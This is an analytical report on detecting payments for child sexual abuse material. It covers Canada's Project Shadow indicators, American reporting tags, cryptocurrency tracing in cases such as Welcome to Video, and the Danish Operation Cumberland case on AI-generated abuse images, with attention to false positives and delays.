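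Firms are meant to look for several signs together, which FINTRAC calls "a constellation of factors". But one innocent fact, such as a girlfriend abroad, can produce most of those signs.

### What a mistaken report costs

A false report puts an innocent person's name, accounts and payments into a government database under suspicion of sexually exploiting children. Because the report is secret, the person cannot correct it. Border officers can also receive financial intelligence, so the person might be questioned at an airport without learning why. A mistaken alert about a suspected sextortion victim is much less harmful, because the usual response is a call to offer help.

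Losing an account is a more immediate harm. ICMEC Australia notes that when larger banks "debank" high-risk customers by closing their accounts, offenders may move to smaller banks with weaker checks, so it urges smaller banks to be vigilant. An innocent customer whose account is closed also has to move, and he may look like one of these offenders to his new bank.

He will also find it hard to contest the closure. A bank that closes an account after filing a report cannot mention the report, so it may give him a vague reason or none. He cannot explain that the woman is his fiancée if he does not know that the payments to her are the issue. Asking him about them before deciding would be the simplest way to clear him, but FINTRAC warns staff against unusual questions that might tip a customer off. There is no known count of innocent customers who have lost accounts over suspected child exploitation,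 and secrecy would make one difficult because many of them would not know why their accounts were closed.

When a bank closes an innocent customer's account, the customer's family can lose money too. If he supports three children in Davao, their school fees stop until he finds another way to send them. A bank therefore needs stronger evidence than an alert before it closes an account, but it should not keep accounts open for people it has good reason to think are buying abuse. Some of Westpac's customers went on paying for months after the bank had noticed them.

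### Do analysts and combined signs remove the errors?

Defenders of monitoring reply that analysts review the alerts and report only the suspicious ones. Redhead's figures partly support this. If 2 to 10 percent of alerts become reports, then analysts discard at least nine out of ten, and the authorities never hear about most customers whom the software wrongly flags.

In the illustration, if analysts reported 10 percent of the 50,800 flagged customers, they would file 5,080 reports. Even if they recognised all 800 buyers, only 16 percent of the reports would be about buyers. If they reported 2 percent, or 1,016 people, the share could reach 79 percent, but only if they never overlooked a buyer. Analysts would have to do this without seeing chat logs or streams. They can often clear a customer, for instance by finding that the customer and the recipient share an address, but proving from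 bank records that someone is a buyer is much harder. They also have a legal incentive to report when in doubt.

Combining signs does work: the 2025 model used six facts together and wrongly flagged only one person in 300, though it missed almost half of the buyers. But the gain in the illustration depended on the assumption that innocent customers who trip the first rule are no more likely than others to trip the second. In practice, signs tend to occur together. The man with a girlfriend abroad, for example, sends small sums, sends them at night, and flies out to visit her. If the second sign kept 40 percent of the false flags instead of 5 percent, about 20,000 innocent customers would still be flagged along with the 480 buyers, and precision would be 2.3 percent instead of 16 percent.

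When Cubitt and colleagues added criminal histories, a seemingly promising independent sign, to the 2025 model, its accuracy improved only marginally. Of the 207 buyers in the 2021 study, which drew on the same data, 47 percent had no criminal record for a model to use.

The reply is therefore right that review protects many innocent people, but when buyers are very rare, neither review nor combining warning signs can be relied on to remove most of the errors. An alert is a fair reason to look at a customer's other payments, but not to close his account or send police to his door.

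Starting from a known facilitator avoids much of the problem, since few people have an innocent reason to send money to someone who sells the abuse of children. A boyfriend the facilitator has deceived might have one. However, this approach covers few facilitators. The 118 arrests led AUSTRAC to 299 people in Australia, but Brown cites an estimate of almost a quarter of a million facilitators in the Philippines in 2022, so a list of 118 would cover about one in 2,000. Unless a buyer's facilitator is arrested or the buyer is caught some other way, a bank can notice him only by the pattern of his payments.

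## Canada's Project Shadow and the sharing of warning signs

Banks can recognise buyers by their payments only if they know how buyers pay, and few banks have enough known cases to work that out alone. Canadian banks can draw on Project Shadow, a partnership led by Scotiabank, one of the country's largest banks, and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, a charity that runs the national tip line for online child exploitation. FINTRAC and several police forces support it. Much of the partners' work goes into a public list of indicators. FINTRAC issued the first list in December 2020 and replaced it on 27 November 2025, according to regalert.today's *FINTRAC publishes updated money laundering indicators* (2025).

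### Making a typology

A typology starts with people already under suspicion. For FINTRAC's *Operational alert* (2020), analysts reviewed suspicious transaction reports on online child exploitation and the intelligence FINTRAC had sent to police on the subject. They looked for features the suspects shared, such as their ages, the hours when they sent money and the countries it went to. The partners can add what payment records leave out, because police know what a suspect kept on his phone and the charity hears from children and parents how offenders make contact.

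FINTRAC then publishes the shared features as indicators for every firm that has to report. A bank can turn some of them into software rules, such as one that flags several small transfers to the same high-risk country within a week. Others, such as a man having no apparent legitimate connection to the woman he pays, need a person's judgement.

FINTRAC also asks firms to include "#Project SHADOW" or "#SHADOW" where the analyst explains the suspicion in the report. The tag helps FINTRAC distinguish these reports from others about small transfers abroad, and makes them easier to gather again when analysts revise the indicators. But it records only the bank's suspicion, so a report on an innocent man sending money to his fiancée in Cebu carries the same tag as a report on a buyer. The partners publish indicators but not customers' account details, which privacy law makes much harder to share.

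### One payment of CAD 400

FATF describes a Canadian case in which a victim sent a sexually explicit video to someone they met online, who then threatened to circulate it unless the victim paid CAD 400. The victim paid. Police learned of the threat and passed the details to FINTRAC. Separately, a firm flagged the payment because it matched FINTRAC's indicators. FINTRAC traced the money and gave police account numbers at several Canadian banks, along with other details that could identify the people behind them. Police used this information to investigate the extorter.

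The police already knew about this crime, so the indicators did not uncover it, but the financial records led to accounts that the victim probably knew nothing about. The police, in turn, knew that the payment was extortion, which a bank could only suspect. FATF mentions no arrest and gives no dates, so it is unclear whether the information came in time to freeze any money. The firm did well to notice the payment, because FATF published the case eight months before FINTRAC first issued public indicators for sextortion.

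### What changed between the two lists

The table compares the 2020 findings with those in the replacement, FINTRAC's *Operational Alert* of 2025.

| | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Age of most suspects | 40s and 50s | Late 20s to 60s |
| Usual size of a transfer abroad | Under CAD 100 | Often under CAD 200 |
| Main destinations | Philippines, Thailand, Colombia, United States, Ghana, Ukraine, Dominican Republic, Romania, Jamaica, Russia | Philippines, Thailand, Dominican Republic, Colombia, Mexico |
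| Indicators for sextortion | None | Five |
| References to AI-generated material | None | In two indicators |

In both years nearly all the suspects were men, with a wide range of occupations, and buying was more common than producing or selling. Most of the money for live-streamed abuse went through money services businesses, and by 2025 mainly through their apps and websites. Senders often paid the same person several times a week, or several times in one day, with a fee each time. Someone supporting a family could save on fees by sending one larger sum, so the repeated fees suggest that each payment bought something separate, though the sender may also have had only a little money at a time.

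The 2025 findings include a second kind of buyer, who barely appears in the earlier ones. Men in their 20s and 30s sent small P2P payments, usually under CAD 200, to several sellers. Firms also increasingly reported men in their late 20s and 30s who paid with cryptocurrency, often CAD 5 to CAD 50 at a time.

FINTRAC also tightened some of its indicators. The 2020 list included "purchases at online merchants", which would fit almost any customer with a bank card. The nearest equivalent in 2025 is excessive purchases from online merchants that provide gift cards. Gaming platforms now count only if they are known to attract minors and have a chat function. These changes should reduce false positives, although each bank still has to decide how much is excessive. The age range, however, has widened to "late 20s to 60s", which covers most men of working age, so age is now of little use in identifying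 suspects.

FINTRAC's indicators mention AI-generated material twice, once for buyers and once for sellers. Both describe small, frequent P2P payments with notes that mention certain kinds of website, including sites that host such material. But FINTRAC's account of the transactions it analysed contains nothing about AI, so these indicators seem to be a precaution rather than a pattern that analysts found in banks' reports. They also work only if the payer mentions the site in a payment note, and few payers write notes.

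### Disclosures, charges and delays

FINTRAC calls the intelligence it sends to police and other agencies a disclosure. According to its *2024–25 Annual Report*, Project Shadow produced 57 disclosures that year, which named 157 subjects. Those 57 disclosures were about 2 percent of the 2,730 FINTRAC made on all crimes. Project Protect, a similar partnership against human trafficking, produced 316.

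FINTRAC sent 38 of the 57 disclosures proactively, without a request, so police may not have known of the people in them. That is two-thirds, compared with 23 percent across all of FINTRAC's work. Project Shadow is small, but it seems unusually good at bringing new people to police attention.

It is harder to find out what happened to those people. In September 2024 Ottawa police credited FINTRAC's help in an investigation, run jointly with American and federal Canadian officers, that led to charges of child abuse and of making and possessing abuse material. In March 2025 they credited FINTRAC again after an offender admitted sexual interference and making abuse material. The court sentenced the offender to just over six years and ordered restitution to the child, the first sentence of its kind in Canada. The two announcements may concern the same person. It is unclear from either whether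 a bank's report started the investigation or only added to it. There is no known public count of tagged reports, the arrests they led to or the children police safeguarded as a result.

Delay is a problem across FINTRAC's work. In October 2026, Canada's auditor general found that FINTRAC took an average of 112 days to deliver intelligence after police or security agencies raised a concern, according to *Auditor general finds persistent weaknesses at Canada's money laundering watchdog* (Chouiekh, 2026). Half of the recipients surveyed said the intelligence arrived too late to be useful. FINTRAC replied that it had sped up its work, citing a FATF evaluation in which 40 percent of urgent cases led to a disclosure within 10 days and the rest within 30. Even 10 days would be too slow to help a child who is being extorted.

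The 112-day figure covers responses to requests, not the proactive disclosures that make up most of Project Shadow's output. In the auditor general's survey, only 35 percent of respondents said that proactive intelligence led to new investigations most or all of the time. FINTRAC reports that 96 percent of the feedback it received in 2024–25 rated its intelligence actionable. But it received only 146 feedback forms that year, and intelligence counts as actionable even if it just confirms what investigators already know. The survey question is the stricter test of whether FINTRAC finds offenders whom police would otherwise miss.

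Money services businesses carry most of these payments, and FINTRAC revoked the registrations of 82 of them in 2025–26, up from 12 the year before, according to The Canadian Press' *Financial transactions watchdog steps up action against money service businesses* (2026). FINTRAC focused on the sector because of money laundering and terrorist financing, not child exploitation. The revocations could still help against child exploitation, since payments through a firm that ignores the rules may never lead to a report.

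### The American tags

The United States has a similar system of tags. On 16 September 2021, nine months after the first Canadian list, FinCEN issued a notice on online child sexual exploitation and asked firms to include the term "OCSE-FIN-2021-NTC3" in related reports. The term is still on FinCEN's public list of tags, which covers dozens of subjects from mail theft to human trafficking. In September 2025 FinCEN added a separate term for financially motivated sextortion.

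Two terms let an American analyst separate reports about people who pay for abuse from reports about people who pay because someone is threatening them. Canada's single tag covers both, so an analyst has to read the report to know whether the payer is a suspect or a victim. However, the American approach makes the statistics harder to follow. If reports with the 2021 term fell after September 2025, banks might have just started using the new one.

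As with the Philippine figures, a rise in tagged reports might come from closer attention by banks rather than more crime. The $5,000 threshold leaves many small buyers out of the American figures.

### When indicators confirm themselves

FINTRAC bases its indicators partly on reports from banks, which decide whom to report partly by using those indicators. Offenders who do not match the current indicators may therefore never appear in the data used to develop later ones.

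Some invented numbers show how this could happen. Suppose 1,000 people buy abuse material. Half are older men who wire money abroad, and half are younger men who pay through apps. The indicators come from past cases of older men, so they catch 40 percent of the older buyers and 4 percent of the younger ones. Banks report 200 older men and 20 younger men. An analyst who studies those reports won't see the 480 younger buyers the banks missed, and will conclude that 91 percent of buyers are older men, when the true figure is 50 percent. If the analyst then adjusts the indicators to fit older men more closely, the next reports will be even more skewed.

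FINTRAC's lists show signs of this problem. Both the 2020 and the 2025 indicators for transfers to high-risk countries specify that the sender is male. A bank that follows them closely will report men, so the finding that nearly all suspects are male partly results from the indicators. The finding may well be right, since FATF also believes that buyers are typically men, but banks' reports cannot show how many women the indicators miss.

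The 2025 indicators for purchases of childlike sex dolls, which are illegal in Canada, are another example. FINTRAC notes that every report with signs of such a purchase also had signs that the customer was buying abuse material. This may be because everyone who buys a doll also buys abuse material, or because banks reported doll buyers only when something else about them already looked suspicious.

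The lists also don't compare suspects with other customers. In 2020 FINTRAC found that suspects usually sent money between 6 and 9 in the evening, mostly on Thursdays and Fridays. Many people with day jobs and a Friday payday might do the same. Cubitt and colleagues found that frequent payments were more typical of ordinary senders than of buyers, which they could discover only because they had a comparison group.

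The buyers police detect tend to be older men, but FATF warns that younger buyers may be better at hiding their online activity or payments. It does not measure how many go undetected.

### Cases from outside the loop

Indicators can be defended because police also find offenders without relying on banks. Police get names from sellers' devices, technology companies and foreign police, including the names of some offenders no bank has reported. Analysts can look up these people's payment records and learn what their banks missed.

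After the authorities broke up a child trafficking network in the Philippines, another country sent police in Jersey, in the Channel Islands, an intelligence package that led them to a local man. He had paid the network through PayPal and had travelled to the Philippines to abuse children. His chat logs contained payment references and instructions for collecting the money, and showed that he had also topped up mobile phones for the network. A bank analyst looking only for transfers might not have thought to check for phone credit. He was convicted of possessing indecent images of children and died in prison.

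Police sometimes start from the abuse material itself, without needing a suspicious payment. In 2022 officers from several countries, including Canada, analysed recordings of live-streamed abuse that offenders had posted on dark web forums. They referred 77 victims to 12 countries and also referred 10 offenders, four of whom police had arrested by October 2024.

FINTRAC seems to have used more outside evidence over time. It based the 2020 indicators on its own disclosures and on banks' reports. For 2025 it added other Canadian and international sources, and its partners included AUSTRAC, the Philippine Anti-Money Laundering Council and International Justice Mission, a charity that works on trafficking cases. Younger buyers now appear, and Mexico is now among the main destinations, which shows that new patterns can make their way into the indicators. It is unclear whether the buyers changed,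 banks became better at spotting them or FINTRAC's new sources revealed them.

These outside sources also have gaps. Arrests in the Philippines expose people who pay sellers there, the group of buyers that banks already know best. Technology companies made nearly 36 million reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in 2023, but five companies accounted for more than 91 percent. Scanning tools that recognise known images are also of little use against live streams. Both the banks and the other sources could miss a younger buyer who deals with sellers outside the Philippines on a service that reports little. Project Shadow's proportion of proactive disclosures makes it valuable, but also suggests that it relies more on banks' reports than FINTRAC's other work does.

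FINTRAC could measure how many buyers its indicators miss by taking buyers whom police had found through an arrest, a company's report or a foreign tip, and counting how many the indicators would have flagged from their earlier payments. Cubitt and colleagues ran a similar test of their model on people who had paid arrested facilitators, but no comparable test of FINTRAC's list is known. To be useful, the test would also have to report results for younger buyers separately, because the indicators could score well overall by catching only older men.

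## Tracing cryptocurrency payments for abuse material

An indicator describes how buyers tend to behave, so a bank that relies on one is always partly guessing. With cryptocurrency, investigators can sometimes start from the seller instead, as AUSTRAC did with the 118 arrested facilitators. Bitcoin users send money between addresses, which work like account numbers. The blockchain, a public ledger, records the sending address, receiving address and amount of every payment, but no names. Investigators get the names from exchanges, where customers swap ordinary money for cryptocurrency and have to identify themselves. An investigator who knows a seller's address can therefore list every payment to it and ask the exchanges who sent them.

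### Welcome to Video

Welcome to Video was a site on the dark web, which people reach through software that hides their location. It sold videos of child sexual abuse for Bitcoin from June 2015 until police closed it in March 2018. According to *Remarks at the Welcome to Video Press Conference* by Downing, a senior Justice Department official, US investigators found the site in August 2017 while following illicit cryptocurrency payments. Downing also credited Chainalysis, a company that sells blockchain tracing, with significant help.

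Payments led investigators to the site, but they found its operator through a mistake he had made. On 1 September 2017 they discovered that the site's home page exposed the internet address of its server, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Verified Complaint for Forfeiture in Rem* (2019). The address belonged to the home of Jong Woo Son in South Korea, where police seized the server the following March. When American officials announced the case in October 2019, the head of the tax agency's criminal investigators said Bitcoin tracing had located the server, but the complaint suggests that tracing played a smaller part in that step.

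By then police had arrested 337 users around the world. They had also rescued at least 23 children in the United States, Spain and the United Kingdom whom users of the site were abusing, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *South Korean National and Hundreds of Others Charged Worldwide*. Investigators used data from the seized server to send leads to 38 countries. The server's records matched customers' accounts to their payments and downloads, so it is impossible to tell how many of the arrested users the police would have found from the ledger alone.

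Son was serving an 18-month sentence in South Korea when the case became public, while some of the others charged were serving up to 15 years, according to Lincoln Daily News' *Dark web child porn bust leads to 338 arrests worldwide*.

### From an address to a name

Investigators seem to have found at least one buyer without using the server. Police arrested Richard Gratkowski in January 2018, two months before they seized the server. He was a former special agent of Homeland Security Investigations, one of the agencies running the case. The Fifth Circuit's ruling on his appeal, *United States of America v. Richard Nikolai Gratkowski* (2020), describes how agents identified him.

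The site gave each customer account its own Bitcoin address for payments. An undercover agent opened an account, which gave investigators one address that certainly belonged to the site. An organisation with many addresses often moves its money into a central one, and those transfers are visible on the ledger. Investigators can infer that many addresses sending their money to the same place have one owner. Such a group is called a cluster. The agents hired an outside service to identify the site's cluster.

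They then served a subpoena on Coinbase, a large American exchange, for information on every customer who had sent Bitcoin to any address in the cluster. Coinbase named Gratkowski, among others. Agents used this information to get a warrant to search his house, where they found a hard drive containing abuse material and he admitted to being a customer of the abuse site. He pleaded guilty and received 70 months in prison.

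Gratkowski argued that the agents should have had a warrant before they analysed the ledger or approached Coinbase. The judges rejected both claims, reasoning that anyone can read the ledger and that he had chosen to deal through an exchange, whose records they compared to a bank's. American investigators in the states the court covers can therefore use one subpoena to get the names of all of an exchange's customers who paid a site.

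The payments themselves would have attracted little attention. Welcome to Video received at least 7,300, worth just over $370,000 at the time, or about $50 each. Prosecutors sought the contents of 24 exchange accounts. The holder of one had sent the site a single payment worth about $15 and downloaded at least 98 videos. Some buyers typed their site username into the note attached to the payment.

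Most users, however, left no payment to trace. The site had set up more than 1.3 million addresses, so at most about one in 180 can have received money. Many accounts may have been duplicates or idle. But customers could also earn downloads by referring new members or uploading videos. Someone who was abusing a child and filming it could therefore use the site for years without paying, which makes payment tracing weakest at identifying the users who may be most dangerous.

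### Subscriptions and small payments

FINTRAC describes a pattern with one more step than Gratkowski's. The buyer first moves cryptocurrency from an exchange to a personal address and pays the seller from there. Payments from many buyers then go to a single address. Repeated payments of CAD 5 to CAD 50 from the same buyer are probably for a subscription.

The buyer's bank can see only that he bought cryptocurrency, as millions of people do. His exchange can see more, because the ledger also shows where the money went after it left the personal address. Sending the money through that address weakens the evidence, since somebody else may control it. The small repeated payments are also weak evidence, because he might be paying for a lawful subscription. The pattern becomes incriminating when the final address is known to belong to a seller of abuse material.

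Chainalysis described a similar market in a February 2026 analysis that Asia Times republished. Most sellers have moved from charging for each item to subscriptions, which typically cost less than $100 a month. About half of all payments for CSAM are under $100. Some of the material comes from groups that use sextortion to make children produce images and then sell the images for cryptocurrency, so there is a payment even when the extortion itself involves none.

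In July 2025, after a lead from British police, Chainalysis identified one of the largest abuse sites on the dark web. The site had used more than 5,800 cryptocurrency addresses and taken more than $530,000 since July 2022, which is more than Welcome to Video earned. But that averages less than $15,000 a month, which about 300 subscribers at a time could have produced by paying $50 a month each.

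The site had been taking payments for three years by then. The payments were on publicly searchable ledgers, but Chainalysis needed the police lead to recognise what they were for. The company also gets payment details from the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity whose analysts collect them from websites that sell abuse material.

### What American firms reported

FinCEN's *Use of Convertible Virtual Currency for Suspected Online Child Sexual Exploitation* examines 2,311 reports that American firms filed over two years linking cryptocurrency to child exploitation or human trafficking. Of these, 95 percent mentioned CSAM, and most described customers who bought it or exchanged the proceeds of selling it for ordinary money.

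| | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports linking cryptocurrency to child exploitation or trafficking | 336 | 1,975 |
| Share of all trafficking-related reports | 6% | 29% |
| Value | $133 million | $278 million |
| Value without one report of $164 million | $133 million | $114 million |
| Cryptocurrency reports on any crime | 42,751 | 92,394 |

The number of reports rose almost sixfold, while cryptocurrency reports on all crimes roughly doubled, so the general growth of cryptocurrency explains only part of the rise. FinCEN could not determine the cause, but suggested that its September 2021 notice on child exploitation might have made firms more alert. The same difficulty affects the Philippine figures.

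The dollar values are even less informative. Excluding one report about a suspected marketplace, the total fell in 2021. The remaining reports average about $58,000 each, hundreds of times the price of a typical subscription, so they must include much money that did not buy abuse material.

The reports included more than 1,800 Bitcoin addresses that firms connected with these crimes, which investigators could use directly. One report can expose a seller's address, which investigators can then use to find the seller's buyers at every other exchange. But the smallest buyers may never appear in a report, because their payments can stay below the reporting threshold for years.

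FinCEN's study also came out more than two years after the last report it covers. ABA Banking Journal's *FinCEN reports rise in virtual currency use for human trafficking* (2024) dates it to 13 February 2024. More recently, the Dutch FIU's annual report for 2025 describes a sharp increase in cryptocurrency payments for abuse images, according to NL Times' *Sharp increase in crypto payments for online child sexual abuse footage* (2026). The report also warns that the money often goes to companies outside Europe, which makes it hard to follow.

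### Buyers found in 2026

In August 2026 Chainalysis announced the results of Operation Lighthouse, led by the National Cyber-Forensics and Training Alliance, an American non-profit. Exchanges including Binance and Coinbase took part, as did Europol and the Australian, British and Canadian police. After months of preparation, the partners spent several days working on 29,120 cryptocurrency addresses and other digital identifiers from more than 100 sites and forums. ETtoday's *掃蕩加密貨幣犯罪 全球逾7700嫌疑帳戶涉兒少性剝削* (2026) reports that the operation produced 14,300 leads and identified more than 7,700 suspect accounts at 11 exchanges and payment platforms.

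The suspects lived in 125 countries and included police officers, medical workers and teachers, some with jobs that gave them access to children. Investigators connected some of the accounts to 16 registered sex offenders. Even if each held several accounts, their accounts would be a very small share of the total, so a bank or exchange that watched only registered offenders would have missed nearly all the suspects.

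Lighthouse identified far more people than the Australian search that began with 118 arrests, but its 7,700 accounts are still only under suspicion. Chainalysis expects prosecutions to continue into 2027. Nobody can calculate how many of the accounts belong to offenders until courts have decided many of the cases.

In an earlier, smaller operation, police in seven countries, including Norway, Germany and Canada, arrested 28 men in early June on suspicion of paying for access to abuse forums on the dark web. The men were between 22 and 54 years old, according to South China Morning Post's *Norway police says 28 arrested in international child porn operation* (2026). The youngest are below the age range in FINTRAC's indicators, as one might expect when police start from a seller's records or payments rather than a profile of the typical buyer.

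### Privacy coins

The 28 men had paid in Monero, a privacy coin designed to hide the parties and amounts on its ledger. Norway's criminal investigation service says it can now trace some Monero payments, according to Clubic's *La police affirme avoir trouvé comment remonter des paiements en Monero* (2026). The arrests are good evidence that privacy coins do not always protect buyers, but the police said only that they could trace some payments, and the number of arrests does not show how many buyers they could not reach.

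How much a privacy coin hides depends on who uses it. Chainalysis found that most sellers still accept mainstream cryptocurrencies and increasingly use Monero afterwards to launder their earnings. This makes sellers harder to catch when they cash out, but their customers' payments remain on a public ledger. If buyers pay in Monero from the start, as the 28 men did, investigators can no longer get a list of customers from the ledger and need a special method or records from elsewhere.

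Chainalysis also points to services that swap one cryptocurrency for another without checking identities. Investigators may be able to follow money into such a service, but it has no verified customer name to give them. In Gratkowski's case, investigators relied on customer information from Coinbase as well as the blockchain.

### Strong matches, long gaps

A payment to a known seller's address is much stronger evidence than anything in a bank's transfer records. Welcome to Video, a site dedicated to abuse material, gave paying customers points that they could spend only on its downloads. Such a payment can still have an innocent explanation. An undercover agent paid the site as part of the investigation, and an account holder might have sent the money for someone else or had his account stolen.

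Investigators can also make mistakes about who owns an address. Such a mistake could be more damaging than a weak indicator, because everyone who had paid the address would look like a buyer. If it belonged to a company that collects payments for many shops, thousands of ordinary customers could come under suspicion. This is one reason investigators had to search Gratkowski's house before anyone could be confident that he was a buyer.

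According to Thomson Reuters, blockchain tracing firms report only what they can prove with more than 99 percent accuracy, and as a result they missed up to 75 percent of the known criminal addresses in test data. Those figures are for cryptocurrency crime in general, but they allow a rough comparison with the invented bank described earlier, whose first rule caught 800 of 1,000 buyers and wrongly flagged about 50,000 other people. Suppose all 1,000 buyers paid in cryptocurrency, an exchange recognised a quarter of the sellers' addresses, and one match in a hundred was wrong. The exchange would find about 250 buyers and flag two or three innocent customers.

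Address matching wrongly flags few people because it ignores everyone who has not paid a listed address. But it would fail to detect the 750 buyers whom the exchange missed, however often they paid, until someone identified their sellers. Bank monitoring can flag a buyer even when nobody has identified the seller.

Because the ledger is permanent, investigators who identify an address in 2025 can look up its payments from 2022, and exchanges that have kept their records can name the senders. This helps find people who have been buying recorded material for years. It would rarely stop a live-streamed assault, because the abuse is over by the time anyone has identified the address.

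### Who supplies the figures

Much of the evidence about the size of this market comes from companies that sell tracing tools to police and exchanges, which gives them a commercial reason to present the crime as large and the tools as effective. Chainalysis's analysis opens with an 85 percent rise in payments to suspected trafficking services in 2025, but that figure combines CSAM with escort services, prostitution networks and recruiters for scam compounds, so it does not measure growth in the sale of abuse material.

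The company's totals are also likely too low. According to Chainalysis' *The 2025 Crypto Crime Report* (2025), its estimates of illicit activity have grown by an average of 25 percent between annual reports. The company generally leaves out ordinary crimes in which cryptocurrency is just the means of payment, because those payments look almost the same as lawful ones on the ledger. A year-to-year rise may therefore mean more crime, or only that the company has identified more addresses.

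Police can check an individual match by searching the suspect's devices, as they did with Gratkowski. Market totals are harder to check. It is also harder to measure how many payments tracing misses. Chainalysis acknowledges that a significant share of CSAM sales takes place directly between individuals, through encrypted messaging apps or the dark web. Someone who sells to a few dozen people this way, whether the images are real or AI-generated, may use an address that no one flags until police arrest him or one of his customers.

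## Operation Cumberland and the sale of AI-generated abuse material

On 26 February 2025, police in several countries arrested people suspected of buying AI-generated CSAM from a man in Denmark. Danish police led the investigation, Operation Cumberland, and Europol, the EU's police agency, coordinated it. Janofsky's *Global crackdown on AI-generated child sexual abuse material leads to 25 arrests* reports 273 suspects, 25 arrests, 33 house searches and 173 seized devices at that point. Europol described the images as fully AI-generated and the case as one of the first of its kind. Users got a password to the man's site after a "symbolic online payment", according to Europol, quoted in the BBC's *Dozens arrested in global hit against AI-generated child abuse*.

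### Twelve euros a customer

Danish courts have since ruled in the case of a man from Randers who is almost certainly the seller. The district and appeal court judgments, published in Retten i Randers' *AM2025.06.12V* (2025), concern a Danish website that sold subscriptions to AI-generated abuse images. They do not mention the operation, but OpenVoiceNews U.K.'s *Authorities Sound Alarm Over Surge in AI-Driven Abuse Content* (2025) connects the case with Europol's suspects.

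The man admitted to having 36,209 images, including duplicates. Between 18 March and 15 November 2023 he sold access by paid subscription, and he also shared images through his website and a chat channel. The courts found that he earned at least €3,329. Across 273 subscribers, that averages about €12 each over eight months, which is near the bottom of FATF's range for a single live-stream payment, so the buyers' banks had little suspicious activity to detect.

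The seller's own account would not have stood out much either. His total takings were below the US reporting threshold for banks, though not the lower one for money services businesses. FATF lists small sums from strangers in many countries as a sign of a facilitator, but people who sell digital work online receive similar payments. At his appeal the man said he ran a business making graphics for companies. A rule strict enough to catch him would probably also flag many illustrators and game designers.

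The site's operator told the district court that he set it up because several other sites had excluded him over the nature of his images, and that he became discreet about its illegal content only later. If that is true, a payment firm that had looked at the site in its first months might have seen what it was selling, but a few €12 payments gave little reason to look. The sites that excluded him had better evidence than his bank and much more reason to report him, but it is not known whether any of them did.

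### The seller came first

According to the Australian Federal Police's *Operation Cumberland* (2025), Danish police arrested the seller, identified 273 subscribers in 19 countries and alerted the authorities in each. Australian officers then gathered evidence on two subscribers, searched their homes in Queensland and New South Wales, and said they had found abuse material on phones and other devices. They charged both men, aged 31 and 38, who were not believed to know each other.

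The Council of Europe's *Denmark, Bosnia and Herzegovina and others* reports that the cybercrime unit in Banja Luka, Bosnia and Herzegovina, also acted on a foreign tip, arresting a man after receiving information from Europol. He had paid for his subscription through PayPal. To connect a subscription with a person, investigators need production orders, which oblige a company to hand over customer, account and transaction records. The Council of Europe presents the case as an example of how its Budapest Convention on cybercrime lets countries obtain such records from one another.

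Payment records therefore helped to identify buyers after the police had caught the seller. No public account of the operation mentions a suspicious activity report from PayPal or a bank, but this does not rule one out, because the law keeps such reports secret and police rarely reveal what first led them to a suspect. The published judgments do not explain how police found the seller. Still, every account that gives an order of events begins with his arrest, and the payments were so small and ordinary that they probably did not lead anyone to him.

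It is also unclear how much the payments added to what was on the seller's own devices. He may have kept a list of customers with email addresses, but a username or throwaway email address does not identify anyone, whereas a payment account usually has a verified name behind it. The payment was also the firmest evidence of what a subscriber had done on the site, because customers took images from a shared storage area and police could not establish how many they had downloaded. A payment proves only that someone bought access, so investigators have to search devices to find out what else that person did, as they did with Gratkowski.

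About one in eleven of the 273 suspects had been arrested by the time of the announcement. Europol expected more arrests and planned warning letters and visits in which officers knock on a suspect's door and ask to look around. A letter seems a sensible response to someone whose only known act is a €12 payment, particularly in a country where the purchase may not be a crime. No count of convictions among the 273 has come to light, so the share who knowingly bought abuse material is unknown. It is probably high, since the site's subject was hard to mistake, but an innocent person whose payment account was stolen would also be on the list.

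Europol dated the seller's arrest to November 2024, three months before the raids, but he may have been arrested a year earlier. The indictment accuses him of possessing the images at about 3.15 p.m. on 15 November 2023, which looks like the time of a police search, and his sales ended that day. The court received the indictment in November 2024, so Europol may have confused the charge with the arrest. If the earlier date is correct, the raids on his customers came more than 15 months after his sales ended. The delay would not have prolonged any abuse shown on the site, because the images were synthetic, but it would have mattered if any customers were abusing children themselves.

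### An eighteen-month sentence and a question of law

The seller had already been convicted when Europol announced the operation. On 8 January 2025 the district court sentenced him to 15 months in prison but suspended 12 of them on conditions that included 200 hours of community service. It also confiscated 25,000 kroner, the value of his earnings. The judges gave weight to the lack of proof that the AI models he used had been trained on real abuse images. He argued that he was keeping paedophiles away from real material, but the judges rejected this because there was no evidence that synthetic images have that effect and the images might encourage offending.

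In June 2025 the appeal court voted five to one to raise his sentence to 18 months and make him serve all of it. The Supreme Court upheld that sentence on 15 October 2026. According to a summary of the ruling in Jyllands-Posten's *Dom stadfæstet* (2026), courts setting a sentence for possessing or distributing such images should disregard whether the people in them are presumably fictional.

The defence had argued that the law was too unclear to convict him. It covered depictions "of persons under 18", and the defence said that an invented child is not a person. According to B.T.'s *Advokat kalder loven uklar i sag om AI-overgreb* (2026), his lawyer accepted that lawmakers had meant to include such images but argued that a citizen must be able to find the crime in the text of the law. The courts held that the test is whether the image looks like a photograph. Without waiting for the Supreme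 Court to rule, the Folketinget, the Danish parliament, used a 2025 bill to extend the offence to computer-generated material, expressly including AI, where the images are true to life.

### Images made to order

Hugh Nelson, a 27-year-old from Bolton in England, made abuse images to order. Customers sent him ordinary photographs of children they knew, and he turned them into abuse images. He charged £80 for a new "character" based on a child and £10 for each further image, according to the Internet Watch Foundation's *Paedophile Hugh Nelson who made AI child abuse images from real pictures* (2024). PetaPixel's *Man Jailed for 18 Years for Making AI-Generated Child Abuse Images* (2024) reports that he earned about £5,000 over 18 months, or £280 a month.

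Police first arrested Nelson in June 2023. In October 2024 Bolton Crown Court sentenced him to 18 years in prison, with six more on licence, after he pleaded guilty to 16 charges. The charges included encouraging the rape of children, so his sentence is not directly comparable to the Danish one. The Crown Prosecution Service's *Man who used AI technology to create child sexual abuse images jailed* covers both the images and the encouragement.

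Published accounts, such as heise online's *England*, credit an undercover investigator with catching him, not a bank. He charged £80 for a character and £10 for a new pose on an internet forum for artists, where those would be ordinary prices for a drawing. To his bank, he might have looked like a hobbyist with a modest second income. Even an analyst who suspected something would have needed to see the pictures or the messages to know what the money was for.

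Payments to Nelson deserved far more attention than their size suggests. Subscribers to the Danish site bought images of children who did not exist, but Nelson's customers sent him photographs of children they knew and had a sexual interest in. A payment record that identifies one of these customers therefore also leads to a child who may be in danger. Nelson's account records would have given police a short list of such people, and any delay in reading them would have mattered. No public report explains whether police used the payments to find his customers.

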